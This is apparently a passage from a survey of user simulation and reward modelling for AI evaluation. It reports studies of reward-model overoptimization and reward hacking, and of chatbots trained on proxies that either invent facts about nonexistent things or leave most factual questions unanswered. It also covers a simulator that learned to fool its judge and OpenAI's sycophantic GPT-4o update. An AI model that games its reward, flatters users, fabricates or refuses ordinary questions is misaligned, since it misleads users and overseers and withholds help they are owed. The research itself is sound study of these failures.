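One remedy is to penalize large network outputs by adding the average of g(x)² to the training error, so that the network contributes only what the theory can't. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, tested this on a simulated pendulum. The theory described an ideal pendulum of unknown frequency, and the network had to model the friction. The penalty cut the error in the frequency from 0.0199 to 0.0004, but the prediction error rose from 0.09 to 0.43, presumably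 because the penalty also limited how well the network could model the friction.

The penalty can also make the theory account for more than it should. In another of Takeishi's tests, the force on a simulated spring had a part proportional to the stretch and a part that depended on the stretch cubed. The theory included only the proportional part, and with the penalty, the estimate of that part's strength had a large error of 0.187. This is probably because a straight line can approximate some of the cubic force, and the penalty favors fits in which the theory explains as much as possible. Similarly, if confused customers hear more repeated questions and would quit more often anyway, a model fitted with a penalty on g would attribute some of the effect of confusion to repetition.

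Takeishi proposes a different remedy, sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for network weights that still fit well after the most harmful small change. The idea is that a network needs finely tuned weights to compensate for a wrong θ, so weights that tolerate such a change are more likely to come with the right one. For the spring, this reduced the error to 0.013. For the pendulum, the frequency error was about 0.004, and predictions were slightly better than with no remedy. The method also recovered parameters well from real measurements in a wind tunnel, but in a test with images from a light tunnel, one version nearly doubled the prediction error. Takeishi suggests that developers can then hold θ fixed at the recovered value and retrain the network, but acknowledges that nothing guarantees this value is correct.

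More varied experiments can also help, even without more data. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, simulated an oscillator with two variables, one following a known equation and the other learned by a small network. With 500 measurements of each variable from a single starting position, the widest confidence interval for any parameter was 881% of the parameter's value. When they split the same number of measurements between two starting positions, it fell to 278%. Removing small, poorly determined weights from the network then reduced it to 84%.

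A network of the size used in this test accounts for all 33 estimated parameters, so the test shows that variety pinned down the learned part, but not that it recovered a named constant. A smaller network may also be less able to absorb a theory. In a related test with no theory, a network with 32 parameters had errors of about 4% from a new starting position, compared with 12% to 14% for one with 1,362.

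Ye and colleagues instead train on several related tasks at once. Suppose a developer has recordings of many pendulums, each with its own friction. The model receives a few swings of one pendulum and has to predict its other swings. The sample swings contain information about the pendulum's friction, which narrows down what the network should contribute. The researchers prove that this makes the hybrid identifiable under certain conditions, and they report that it recovered the parameters of physical systems where ordinary hybrids failed. To apply this to customers, a developer would need several chats with each person. The method would then assume that each customer behaves the same way from one chat to the next, which is less certain than a pendulum behaving the same way from one swing to the next.

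None of these tests involved people. Researchers can compare a pendulum's fitted frequency with the true one, but nobody has a true value for a customer's sensitivity to repetition. The developer could estimate it by having the agent repeat a question in randomly chosen chats. Because the choice is random, the difference in quitting between those chats and the others measures the effect of repetition. The developer could then fix θ at that estimate and train only the network on the ordinary chats.

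Even then, the network could learn an additional effect of repetition from those chats, for example because confused customers are asked repeated questions more often. To rule this out, the developer would have to hide the repeated questions from the network, but customers' replies would often still reveal them.

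## Simulated users

A rule for when customers quit covers only a small part of a simulated user's behavior. The program must also determine what the customer says, what she leaves out and how she reacts to the assistant's mistakes. Developers therefore need to decide in what respects the simulated user should match real people, and how closely.

### Three levels of fidelity

A simulated user can match people at three levels:

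- Outcome fidelity: the assistant succeeds as often with simulated users as with people.
- Behavioral fidelity: simulated users also act like people on the way to that outcome, for instance in how much they write and when they complain.
- Change fidelity: when a developer changes the assistant, simulated users change their behavior as people would.

Suppose people complete their task 60% of the time with a shop's old assistant and would do so 66% of the time with a new one. The table compares these rates with those of two imaginary simulators.

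| | Old assistant | New assistant | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| Simulator A | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| Simulator B | 75% | 81% | 6 points |

Simulator A matches the old assistant's success rate with people, the only human data the developer has, but predicts twice the actual improvement. Simulator B overestimates both assistants' success rates but predicts the improvement correctly. A developer choosing between the two versions needs a simulator like B. A business that wants to know how many customers the new assistant will fail can also use B, by adding the 6-point improvement it predicts to the 60% success rate recorded with people. Oversight tests mostly concern assistants that people haven't used yet, so they need simulators with change fidelity, which predict the difference between versions accurately.

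Behavioral fidelity matters partly because it helps indicate whether a simulator's success rates will remain accurate for a new assistant. A simulator may reach the right success rate through errors that cancel out, such as simulated customers who volunteer too much information but give up too early. With a new assistant, those errors might no longer cancel out.

Google Research's *ConvApparel* also calls for change fidelity, arguing that developers use simulators to improve their agents, so a realistic simulator should react plausibly to agents it hasn't encountered before. Most evaluations don't measure this. *MIMESIS* (2026) scores outcomes and behavior separately, and *UXBench Pro* (2026) separates feedback, content and style, because similar wording doesn't guarantee similar behavior. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) does compare changes, but across user personas rather than across assistants.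 Still, comparing changes can be informative even when absolute rates are far apart, as they were in that study, where people made 0.39 spontaneous remarks per 100 time steps and simulated users made 16.10.

### From agendas to language models

Before language models, developers of automated phone lines tested them with agenda-based simulators. The simulated caller had an explicit goal, such as finding the phone number of a cheap Italian restaurant, and an agenda, which was an ordered list of things still to say. If the system asked about price, a rule moved "cheap" to the top of the list. If the system misheard "Italian" as "Indian", another rule put a correction there. Anyone who knew the rules could work out what the caller might do next, but the caller had no sensible response to situations the rules didn't cover.

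Researchers checked these structured models against records of human calls. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) lists typical measures, including the number of turns, how often callers supplied the details the system asked for, and how often they completed the task. All of these concern outcomes or behavior with an existing system.

Rule-based simulated users can seem less human than those run by a language model. In *UXSim* (2026), ten graduate students rated logs from one searcher of each kind for human-likeness. The rule-based searcher averaged 1.9 out of 5 and the language model averaged 4.1. Many students liked how the language model tried a different approach after a bad search. However, the scores measure how believable the logs looked, not how closely they matched real searches. The language model's logs also included its written "thoughts", which may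 have swayed the students.

The customer in τ-bench is a prompted language model. The prompt sets the customer's goal, as in an agenda-based simulator, and the model's training determines nearly everything else about how the customer behaves. Most such models have been trained to be helpful assistants, so Google Research finds it unsurprising that they are unreasonably patient and play frustrated customers badly.

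Developers have tried two further designs. One is to fine-tune a model on real users' messages, so that it learns to continue the user's side of a conversation. The other is to divide the simulated person into cognitive modules, such as perception and memory, and run them with language models.

### τ-bench with people as customers

Seshadri and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both ran τ-bench tasks with people playing the customer, and kept the automatic scoring.

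Seshadri and colleagues first showed that results depend on the choice of simulator. As the agent on all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could easily mistake this 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent. The researchers couldn't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or had already encountered the benchmark in training.

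To choose tasks for the human study, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks from each of six success levels, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average for the 18 tasks was 50%. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The table shows results for participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group in all four countries. The simulation error is the average absolute difference between the simulated and human success rates at each level.

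| Participants | Agent's success | Simulation error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was. Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 participants in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The study can't fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups, but it shows that a single simulated customer represents some people much better than others.

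Specifying where the simulated customer came from did not reliably reduce simulation error. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the customer a typical local name and a city, the error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria.

Zhou and colleagues compared their 451 participants with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. In one task, a participant returning an air purifier identified himself with only a name and postcode and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o introduced itself in full sentences and needed three. Simulators also tended to redirect the conversation politely in situations where people complained.

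To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four of the scores cover behavior, and the researchers built each one from measures of the form

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) ÷ (sum of the two rates)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The best simulator reached 76.0 on the whole index, while groups of people compared with one another reached 92.7. The behavioral scores compare averages, so a simulator whose customers all behaved like the average person could score well without representing any particular person.

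Four of the 31 simulators had been fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human, but they scored only 46.9 to 67.2. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Small size doesn't explain the scores, because an ordinary model with 7 billion weights scored 69.5. Zhou and colleagues blame a limited ability to follow complex role-playing instructions, so the scores don't show whether training on real users works. The researchers suggest fine-tuning on a separate collection of human conversations.

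### Does simulation flatter agents?

The two studies seem to disagree. Zhou and colleagues found that agents succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation both underestimated and overestimated the agent's success. On tasks where the agent always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0% of them.

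The averages agree better. On the 18 tasks in Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time in simulation and 45.2% with Americans, so simulation overestimated its success rate by about 5 points. The underestimates on individual tasks come partly from how the researchers chose the tasks. If the agent fails a task in all five simulated runs, its success rate with people can't be any lower. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, since an agent that completes a task 15% of the time in simulation will fail five times in a row 44% of the time.

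When the researchers reran the simulation with a less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which is further evidence that the levels were unstable. They attribute the changes to the new instructions, but a task with a true success rate of 60% would miss the 60% level in about two thirds of reruns by chance alone. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the errors at each level.

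How much simulation overstates an agent's performance also depends on who the customers are. The simulated average of 50.0% was nearly right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a developer can't correct the error by subtracting the same number from every simulated result.

Both studies may overstate the problem, because their participants were acting out written instructions. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users, and found the user alone responsible for 62.2% and 40.0% of the failures, respectively. Some participants may have misread their assigned task in a way that a customer with a real problem would not. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by discarding conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played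 the role poorly.

Neither study measured change fidelity, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues also tested five of the simulators with a second agent, and the simulators' ranking stayed largely the same, but they had no conversations between people and that agent.

### Instructions that models exaggerate

Simulated customers can be too polite and forthcoming, so Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and emotional language fell by half even though the prompt asked for frustration. The overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

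*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem on a larger scale, using 600 real conversations with GPT-4o. A simulator pursued each user's goal in a new conversation, and a language model judged whether the simulated and real users matched in five respects. With default prompts, they matched 6% to 8% of the time in each of personality, writing style, information sharing and pacing, and 93% of the time in technical knowledge, which raised the average to 24.2%.

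The original τ-bench instructions include emotional directions, which models exaggerated to very different degrees. When the instructions described the user as "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the emotional directions and 514 without them. Removing the emotional directions raised the agent's success on retail tasks with all six simulators, by 1.8 to 16.7 points. Average success on airline tasks hardly changed.

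This is evidence against adding structure to a simulator by prompt alone. The phrases "act frustrated" and "extremely distraught" have no defined effect, so switching to another model changes how the simulated customer behaves even if the prompt stays the same. The developer also cannot change one assumption at a time, because asking GPT-5-mini for several human habits also made it use more dashes. A programmed patience score, by contrast, follows the same rule whichever model writes the messages.

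Zhu and colleagues had more success with profiles of real users. Each profile lists commands, such as repeating words for emphasis, usually with examples from the user's own messages. The researchers removed examples that came from the test conversation. The profiles raised the average match from 24.2% to 45.3%, although writing style still matched only 26% of the time. The examples show the model how far to take each habit, so the improvement comes at least as much from data as from structure. *SimulatorArena*, a benchmark of 909 conversations about math tutoring and document writing, also reports that simulators with user profiles align closely with human judgments.

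The profiles lowered agents' average success by about 3 points in both parts of τ-bench. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a realistic stress test, but some of the extra difficulty was unrealistic. In one task, the customer wanted to cancel two reservations, but a simulator with a terse profile told the agent to cancel them "as listed", and the agent canceled four. A terse person who wanted to keep the other two would probably have said so. Zhu and colleagues observe that style often overrides the task.

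### When a new assistant changes the customer

Even a simulator that writes convincing messages may fail to measure the difference between two assistants. One reason is that the simulated user can change depending on the assistant, which Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In an experiment with people, participants are assigned to assistants at random, so the two groups are alike on average. A simulated user begins with a short description, such as a 30-year-old man, and the language model infers the rest from the conversation. If a health coach talks in technical terms, the model may continue as a serious athlete, while if the coach uses general terms, it may continue as someone less active.

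For example, suppose a shop compares a brief assistant with a new one that gives long explanations. Half of its real customers are patient and half are impatient. The new assistant is slightly worse for both:

| Satisfied customers | Brief assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 80% | 75% |
| Impatient | 50% | 45% |
| Real mix, half patient | 65% | 60% |
| Simulated mix | 62% | 69% |

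An experiment with people would show a loss of 5 points. But suppose the language model plays a patient customer 80% of the time when it gets long explanations and only 40% of the time when it gets brief replies. Simulated satisfaction is then 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62% for the brief assistant and 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 45 = 69% for the new one. The shop would see a gain of 7 points and release the worse assistant.

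The true effect is the observed effect minus the bias from the change in the mix of customers. Going from 40% to 80% patient customers adds 12 points with either assistant, so the true effect is 7 − 12 = −5 points. In this example, the simulator correctly predicts how satisfied each kind of customer would be, so the entire error comes from the change in the mix of customers it simulates.

A developer can look for drift with negative controls, questions whose answers the assistant can't affect. For example, the developer could ask simulated customers their race or citizenship after each conversation. Lin and colleagues compare the answers given with the old and new assistants using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's share. If 80% of customers gave one answer with the new assistant and 40% did with the old, and everyone else gave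 a second answer, the distance would be (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. With human customers, the distance would be close to zero apart from chance.

Lin and colleagues tested six language models. In one experiment, the models received a person's age and sex, read a statement for or against making border security a priority, and answered a survey question about illegal immigration. In another, they discussed a book or film with an agent told to praise or criticize it. The negative controls showed substantial drift in most cases.

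To reduce drift, the researchers asked the simulated users for more details about themselves, added one set of answers to the description, and repeated the experiment with the same description for both versions. General details such as income and education sometimes increased drift at first. Details related to the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that often employs immigrants, usually reduced it. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled.

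The study had no human participants to compare with, so it doesn't show that the effects settled at the right values. The method also relies on the model's answers about itself, which may include a political party that had no influence on its earlier replies. But a real person's race doesn't depend on which statement they have just read, so the drift is good evidence that such experiments aren't equivalent to randomized trials. Stronger models may not solve the problem, because the two models that Lin and colleagues expected to be worst at inferring context showed very little drift in the film experiment.

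### A user made of modules

One response is to store the user's traits outside the conversation and specify how they affect behavior. Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *COGENT*, do this for a simulated person using a desktop computer. COGENT runs through five modules for each action:

1. Observation captures the screen.
2. Cognition selects what the user notices, retrieves relevant memories and interprets the situation.
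3. Control checks progress, updates states such as frustration, and decides whether to carry on, rest, ask for help or give up.
4. Action Reasoning proposes actions based on what the user remembers and has noticed.
5. Execution finds the chosen target on the screen and moves the mouse or types.

The modules share a memory, an interpretation of the situation and a list of the user's traits and states. They exchange written records. The modules that interpret the situation and choose actions have access to what the user noticed but not to the full screen.

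Chi and colleagues edited these parts one at a time. With an empty memory, the simulated user tried several icons and needed six inputs to open the file manager. With knowledge of the icons in memory, it opened the file manager on the first click. When the researchers added a keyboard shortcut to memory, the simulated user closed a window with the shortcut instead of clicking. Raising its carefulness made it review a form before submitting it. Raising its initial frustration made it ask for help after one failed attempt instead of trying again. The researchers also replaced the module that moves the cursor and, in a separate edit, changed the screen's colors to imitate color blindness. They recorded only one run per condition, so the demonstrations show that the edits can work but don't establish that people would react in the same way.

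In a test on 1,208 recorded human actions, COGENT predicted 59.8% exactly. The same language model, prompted to simulate a user, predicted 53.7%. The difference of 6 points is statistically significant (95% interval 3.0 to 9.2). However, the recording always supplied the next screen, so the test measured one-step prediction, not simulation.

In a separate test on 43 tasks, the simulated users acted on their own. Because COGENT calls the language model several times per action, Chi and colleagues also tested a baseline that used a similar amount of computation to make five proposals and take a majority vote. COGENT's mix of clicks, typing and other actions was closer to people's than the baseline's. Its sequences of actions were not significantly closer, with an average distance from human sequences of 0.511, compared with 0.532 for the baseline. The main comparison behind the 59.8% result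 doesn't include this baseline, so some of COGENT's advantage there may come from extra computation.

The evidence that COGENT's internal states work like human ones is weaker. Chi and colleagues compared seven states, including effort and frustration, with reports from 42 people. Pairs of states that were strongly related in people also tended to be strongly related in COGENT, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But the states had no statistically significant effect on behavior in the relationships tested. People who felt more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard, whereas COGENT's estimate had the opposite sign. These figures come from a single simulated run of 55 tasks, which may be too few to detect a modest effect. Even so, a developer who raised the time pressure in COGENT would have no good reason to trust the resulting change in behavior.

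### Are the modules black boxes too?

A skeptic could object that COGENT only divides one black box into several, since language models run most of its modules. An empty memory doesn't make the simulated user ignorant, because the language model learned about icons and menus in pre-training, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge affects its interpretations. A high frustration level has the same weakness as the description "extremely distraught", because the language model inside the Control module still determines how it affects behavior. The simulated user could also still drift in any trait the list leaves out.

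The division still helps an auditor. If the simulated user doesn't use a button, the auditor can tell from the records whether it failed to notice the button or misunderstood what it was for. A developer can also test one module against human data, or replace it with something simpler. The cursor and color edits demonstrate this most convincingly, because explicit rules determine what they change. COGENT therefore does well on two tests of auditability, changing an assumption and tracing an error, but its assumptions are only partly explicit.

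Some of Chi and colleagues' edits raise doubts about whether the modules correspond to anything in people. Predictions got worse when they withheld the assessment of the previous action. But on these tasks, they found no detectable change when they removed the limits on attention by giving the modules access to the full screen, or when they restricted memory to the current step.

In *OmniSimulator*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead impose structure on a model's training. They trained a small language model to reason in writing under five fixed headings, including the user's profile, recent state and decision-making style, and then predict what users of a video app would do. A larger model wrote the reasoning for the training examples, and the researchers kept only examples that ended in the user's real action. The trained model scored an average of 41.4 out of 100, compared with 34.3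 after training on free-form reasoning and 31.6 after training on answers alone. Without the filtering step, the structured version scored 37.4, so the headings account for only part of the gain.

Chen and colleagues caution that the written reasoning isn't direct evidence of how users think. When the task was to predict a message, the larger model had already seen the real message and only had to justify it. A heading such as "recent state" can therefore improve predictions without describing a real mental state.

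### Simulators trained to pass as people

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, make no assumptions about how people think. They fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights on real users' replies, then applied reinforcement learning. A larger model acted as judge. It saw a user's history and two replies, one real and one simulated, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely the simulated one was to be the user's own. The reward was

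reward = (min(rating, 5) − 1)/6

A rating of 4, which means the judge can't tell the replies apart, earns 0.5, and any rating from 5 to 7 earns 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the score at 0.67 because in early experiments optimization pressure led the simulator to write replies that the judge considered more human than the real ones.

People in the evaluation also compared real replies with simulated ones. They picked the simulated reply as the human one 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% for Reddit discussions, up from 49% and 41% for the same model before reinforcement learning. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time, so the 57% may mean that the simulator had learned what people expect a human reply to look like, despite the limit on the reward.

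This approach produces more convincing messages than a default prompt, but it has no patience or carefulness setting that a developer can inspect or change. The tests also covered only one reply at a time, in conversations that real people had carried on until then, so a simulator could pass all of them and still behave like a different customer when the assistant changes.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) propose a test that applies to any simulator design in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They train assistants against different simulators, keep everything else the same, and measure how well the assistants perform with real people. The test shows whether a simulator is useful for training, even if nobody can say which of its assumptions are correct.

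To check whether simulated users are suitable for evaluation, a developer can test two assistants with both people and simulated users, then compare the difference between the assistants in each case. This requires many conversations. Zhou and colleagues analyzed 495 human conversations with one agent. Another 495 with a second agent would let them measure the difference in success rates to within about 6 percentage points, which is too coarse to detect the effect of most updates to an assistant. A developer with a limited budget would therefore learn more by comparing two very different assistants, such as one that asks for each detail separately and one that asks for everything at once.

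## Reward models

A reward model has a narrower task than a simulated user. The usual design is a grey box with a learned score inside the fixed Bradley-Terry formula, and either part can fail separately. The learned score may favor the wrong answers, which better data can partly correct. The formula assumes that all choices come from one consistent scale of value, and if people don't choose that way, more data of the same kind won't help.

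### The overoptimization curve

A reward model's score partly reflects surface features that correlate with human approval, such as length and a confident tone, and training an AI assistant to maximize the score exaggerates these features in its answers. Overoptimization occurs when the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens. Collecting human judgments at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimized against the proxies and recorded how the gold score changed.

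One method was best-of-n, in which the developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score followed a simple curve:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain is 0.83 with 10 answers and peaks at 1.00 with about 150. It then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, ln d replaces the second d.

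If the proxy's errors were independent of quality and followed a bell curve, more optimization would waste effort but never make the chosen answers worse on average. The fall in the gold score means that the errors did not meet both conditions. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines a proxy that is right about most answers but ranks the very best ones in reverse. Such a proxy looks acceptable under light optimization, but the quality of the chosen answers collapses as optimization increases.

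More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises ln M from 9.2 to 11.5, and so raises the achievable gain by only 12%. The formula closely fitted experiments in which a reward model with 70 billion weights stood in for people. The proof covers every way of using the comparisons, but it treats each answer's quality as unrelated to any other's. A correct structured model could do better than this limit, because its equations would link the quality of answers that nobody has compared to the quality of those that raters have.

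Developers can also omit the separate reward model by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on raters' choices with a loss function derived from the Bradley-Terry formula. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimization with this kind of method too, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

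### Tastes and blind spots

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* which errors training magnifies. They built one proxy reward model from the language model Qwen and another from Llama, drew the training data for both from the same pool of comparisons, and matched their accuracy on new pairs at 80%. They then trained a Qwen chatbot and a Llama chatbot against each proxy, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score.

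Between 41% and 66% of the rise in the proxy score was not matched by a rise in the gold score. The gold score leveled off instead of falling, which the researchers attribute to a penalty on KL divergence. Gao and colleagues had left this penalty out of most of their runs, and when they included it, it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

The two proxies led to opposite faults. Wang, Du and colleagues asked the chatbots ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about studies, towns and companies that don't exist:

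| Chatbot | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen, trained against the Qwen proxy | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, trained against the Qwen proxy | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, trained against the Llama proxy | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, trained against the Llama proxy | 98% | 30% |

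The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, while the Llama proxy gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. After training against the Llama proxy, the Llama chatbot answered 2% of the factual questions correctly, down from 35%. Comparing the proxies' accuracy would not have revealed either fault to a developer.

Training did not make the chatbots noticeably more sycophantic, which here means more likely to agree with a user's wrong suggestion. Both proxies gave sycophantic answers about the same score as other answers, although the gold scores of the sycophantic answers were much lower. Optimization exaggerated the features that a proxy rewarded, but not this fault, which the proxies only failed to detect.

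The chatbots were small, and the "true" quality scores (gold scores) came from other reward models, so the percentages may not carry over to large systems judged by people. The researchers also tested a remedy that needs no theory of how raters behave. For randomly chosen answers, they replaced the proxy score with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of answers instead of 2% increased how often judges preferred the trained chatbot's answers by about 4 percentage points. In practice, the checks would require careful human judgments, which are expensive.

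### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates these causes, so it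 is only moderate evidence about how much the ratings contributed.

The evidence that OpenAI's checks failed is stronger. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions.

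A more accurate model of thumbs-up ratings would not have prevented this. The ratings may have correctly recorded what users liked at that moment. The trial measured much the same thing, so it couldn't serve as an independent check. The mistake was to assume that users wanted whatever they approved of in the moment, and no record of their behavior could have tested that assumption. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

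### Choices that no set of scores can represent

The Bradley-Terry formula can fail even if every rater knows exactly what she wants. Suppose three raters compare three answers. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To predict a choice with probability 2/3, the formula needs a gap of ln 2, or 0.69:

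r(A) − r(B) = 0.69
r(B) − r(C) = 0.69
r(C) − r(A) = 0.69

The left sides add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The right sides add up to 2.08, so no scores can satisfy all three equations. The best the model can do is give every answer the same score and predict 50% for each pair, which means it has learned nothing about these answers. Its average penalty is then 0.693, only slightly higher than the 0.637 of a model that correctly predicts 2/3 for each pair.

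Each of these raters is consistent, and the cycle appears only when a developer pools their choices. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain that one person's choices can also form a cycle when different attributes dominate different comparisons, for example if the person judges one pair by accuracy and another by tone.

Pooling can mislead even without a cycle. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer A, with a score gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a gap of 4. Averaged over all raters, B is ahead by 0.5. But the mild majority picks A 73% of the time and the strong minority picks it 2% of the time, so A wins 52% of all comparisons and the pooled reward model scores it higher. The logistic curve flattens at the ends, which hides how strongly the minority feels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that no method can learn the average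 reward from anonymous choices of this kind. DPO's ranking instead matches the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they win against the others.

### How many kinds of rater are there?

A developer might try to solve this by fitting separate scores for each kind of rater. But comparisons of pairs may not reveal how many kinds there are. Consider three possible groups of raters:

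- Half rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A.
- All six possible rankings are equally common.
- Nobody has a preference, and everyone guesses.

In each group, every pair splits 50–50, so nobody could determine from anonymous votes on pairs, however many, whether the group contains two kinds of rater, six, or one. If each rater ranks all three answers, the first group produces only two of the six possible orders, both with B in the middle. The other groups produce all six orders equally often.

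A ranking helps because it links several choices to the same person. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) therefore argues for collecting preferences among three answers. *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* (MIT News) reports an MIT team's proof that many people's rankings of three options contain information about how preferences for different options are correlated, while two-way comparisons contain none.

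Rankings of three still can't distinguish the last two groups, one in which people disagree and one in which they guess. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that forcing a choice hides indifference and that a better estimation method can't recover information missing from the votes. A developer could let raters answer "no preference" or show them the same pair again, since raters with lasting preferences would tend to repeat their choices and guessers would not.

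Rankings of three answers are also too short to distinguish some mixtures of raters. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two populations. In the first, half the raters rank four answers A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In the second, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. Raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population, but prefer D to C in the second. No set of three answers includes both pairs, so each ranking of three is as common in one population as in the other. More generally, if there are k kinds of rater, rankings of 2k − 1 answers or fewer can leave different mixtures indistinguishable, so a developer would need rankings of at least six answers for three kinds. Li and colleagues lengthen rankings by adding answers from an untuned model and assuming that raters would put them last. A check with trained ranking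 models supported this assumption for over 81% of the added answers.

An explicit theory of choice can partly replace the missing data. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that if there are exactly two kinds of rater and each follows the Bradley-Terry formula, pairs are almost always enough to determine each kind's scores and share once there are five answers. With five answers, each kind has four free scores, since only the gaps between scores count, and the share of each kind adds one more unknown. That makes nine unknowns and ten pairs, whereas four answers give seven unknowns and only six pairs. The proof assumes that the developer knows the exact percentage for every pair, and it doesn't cover cases with a third kind of rater.

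### Richer representations and consistent scores

A reward model can give two answers different scores only if its network represents them differently. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this fact to split the model's excess penalty (its average penalty minus that of a perfect predictor) into two parts. Embedding loss comes from representing different answers the same way, and agreement cost comes from choices that no single set of scores can fit.

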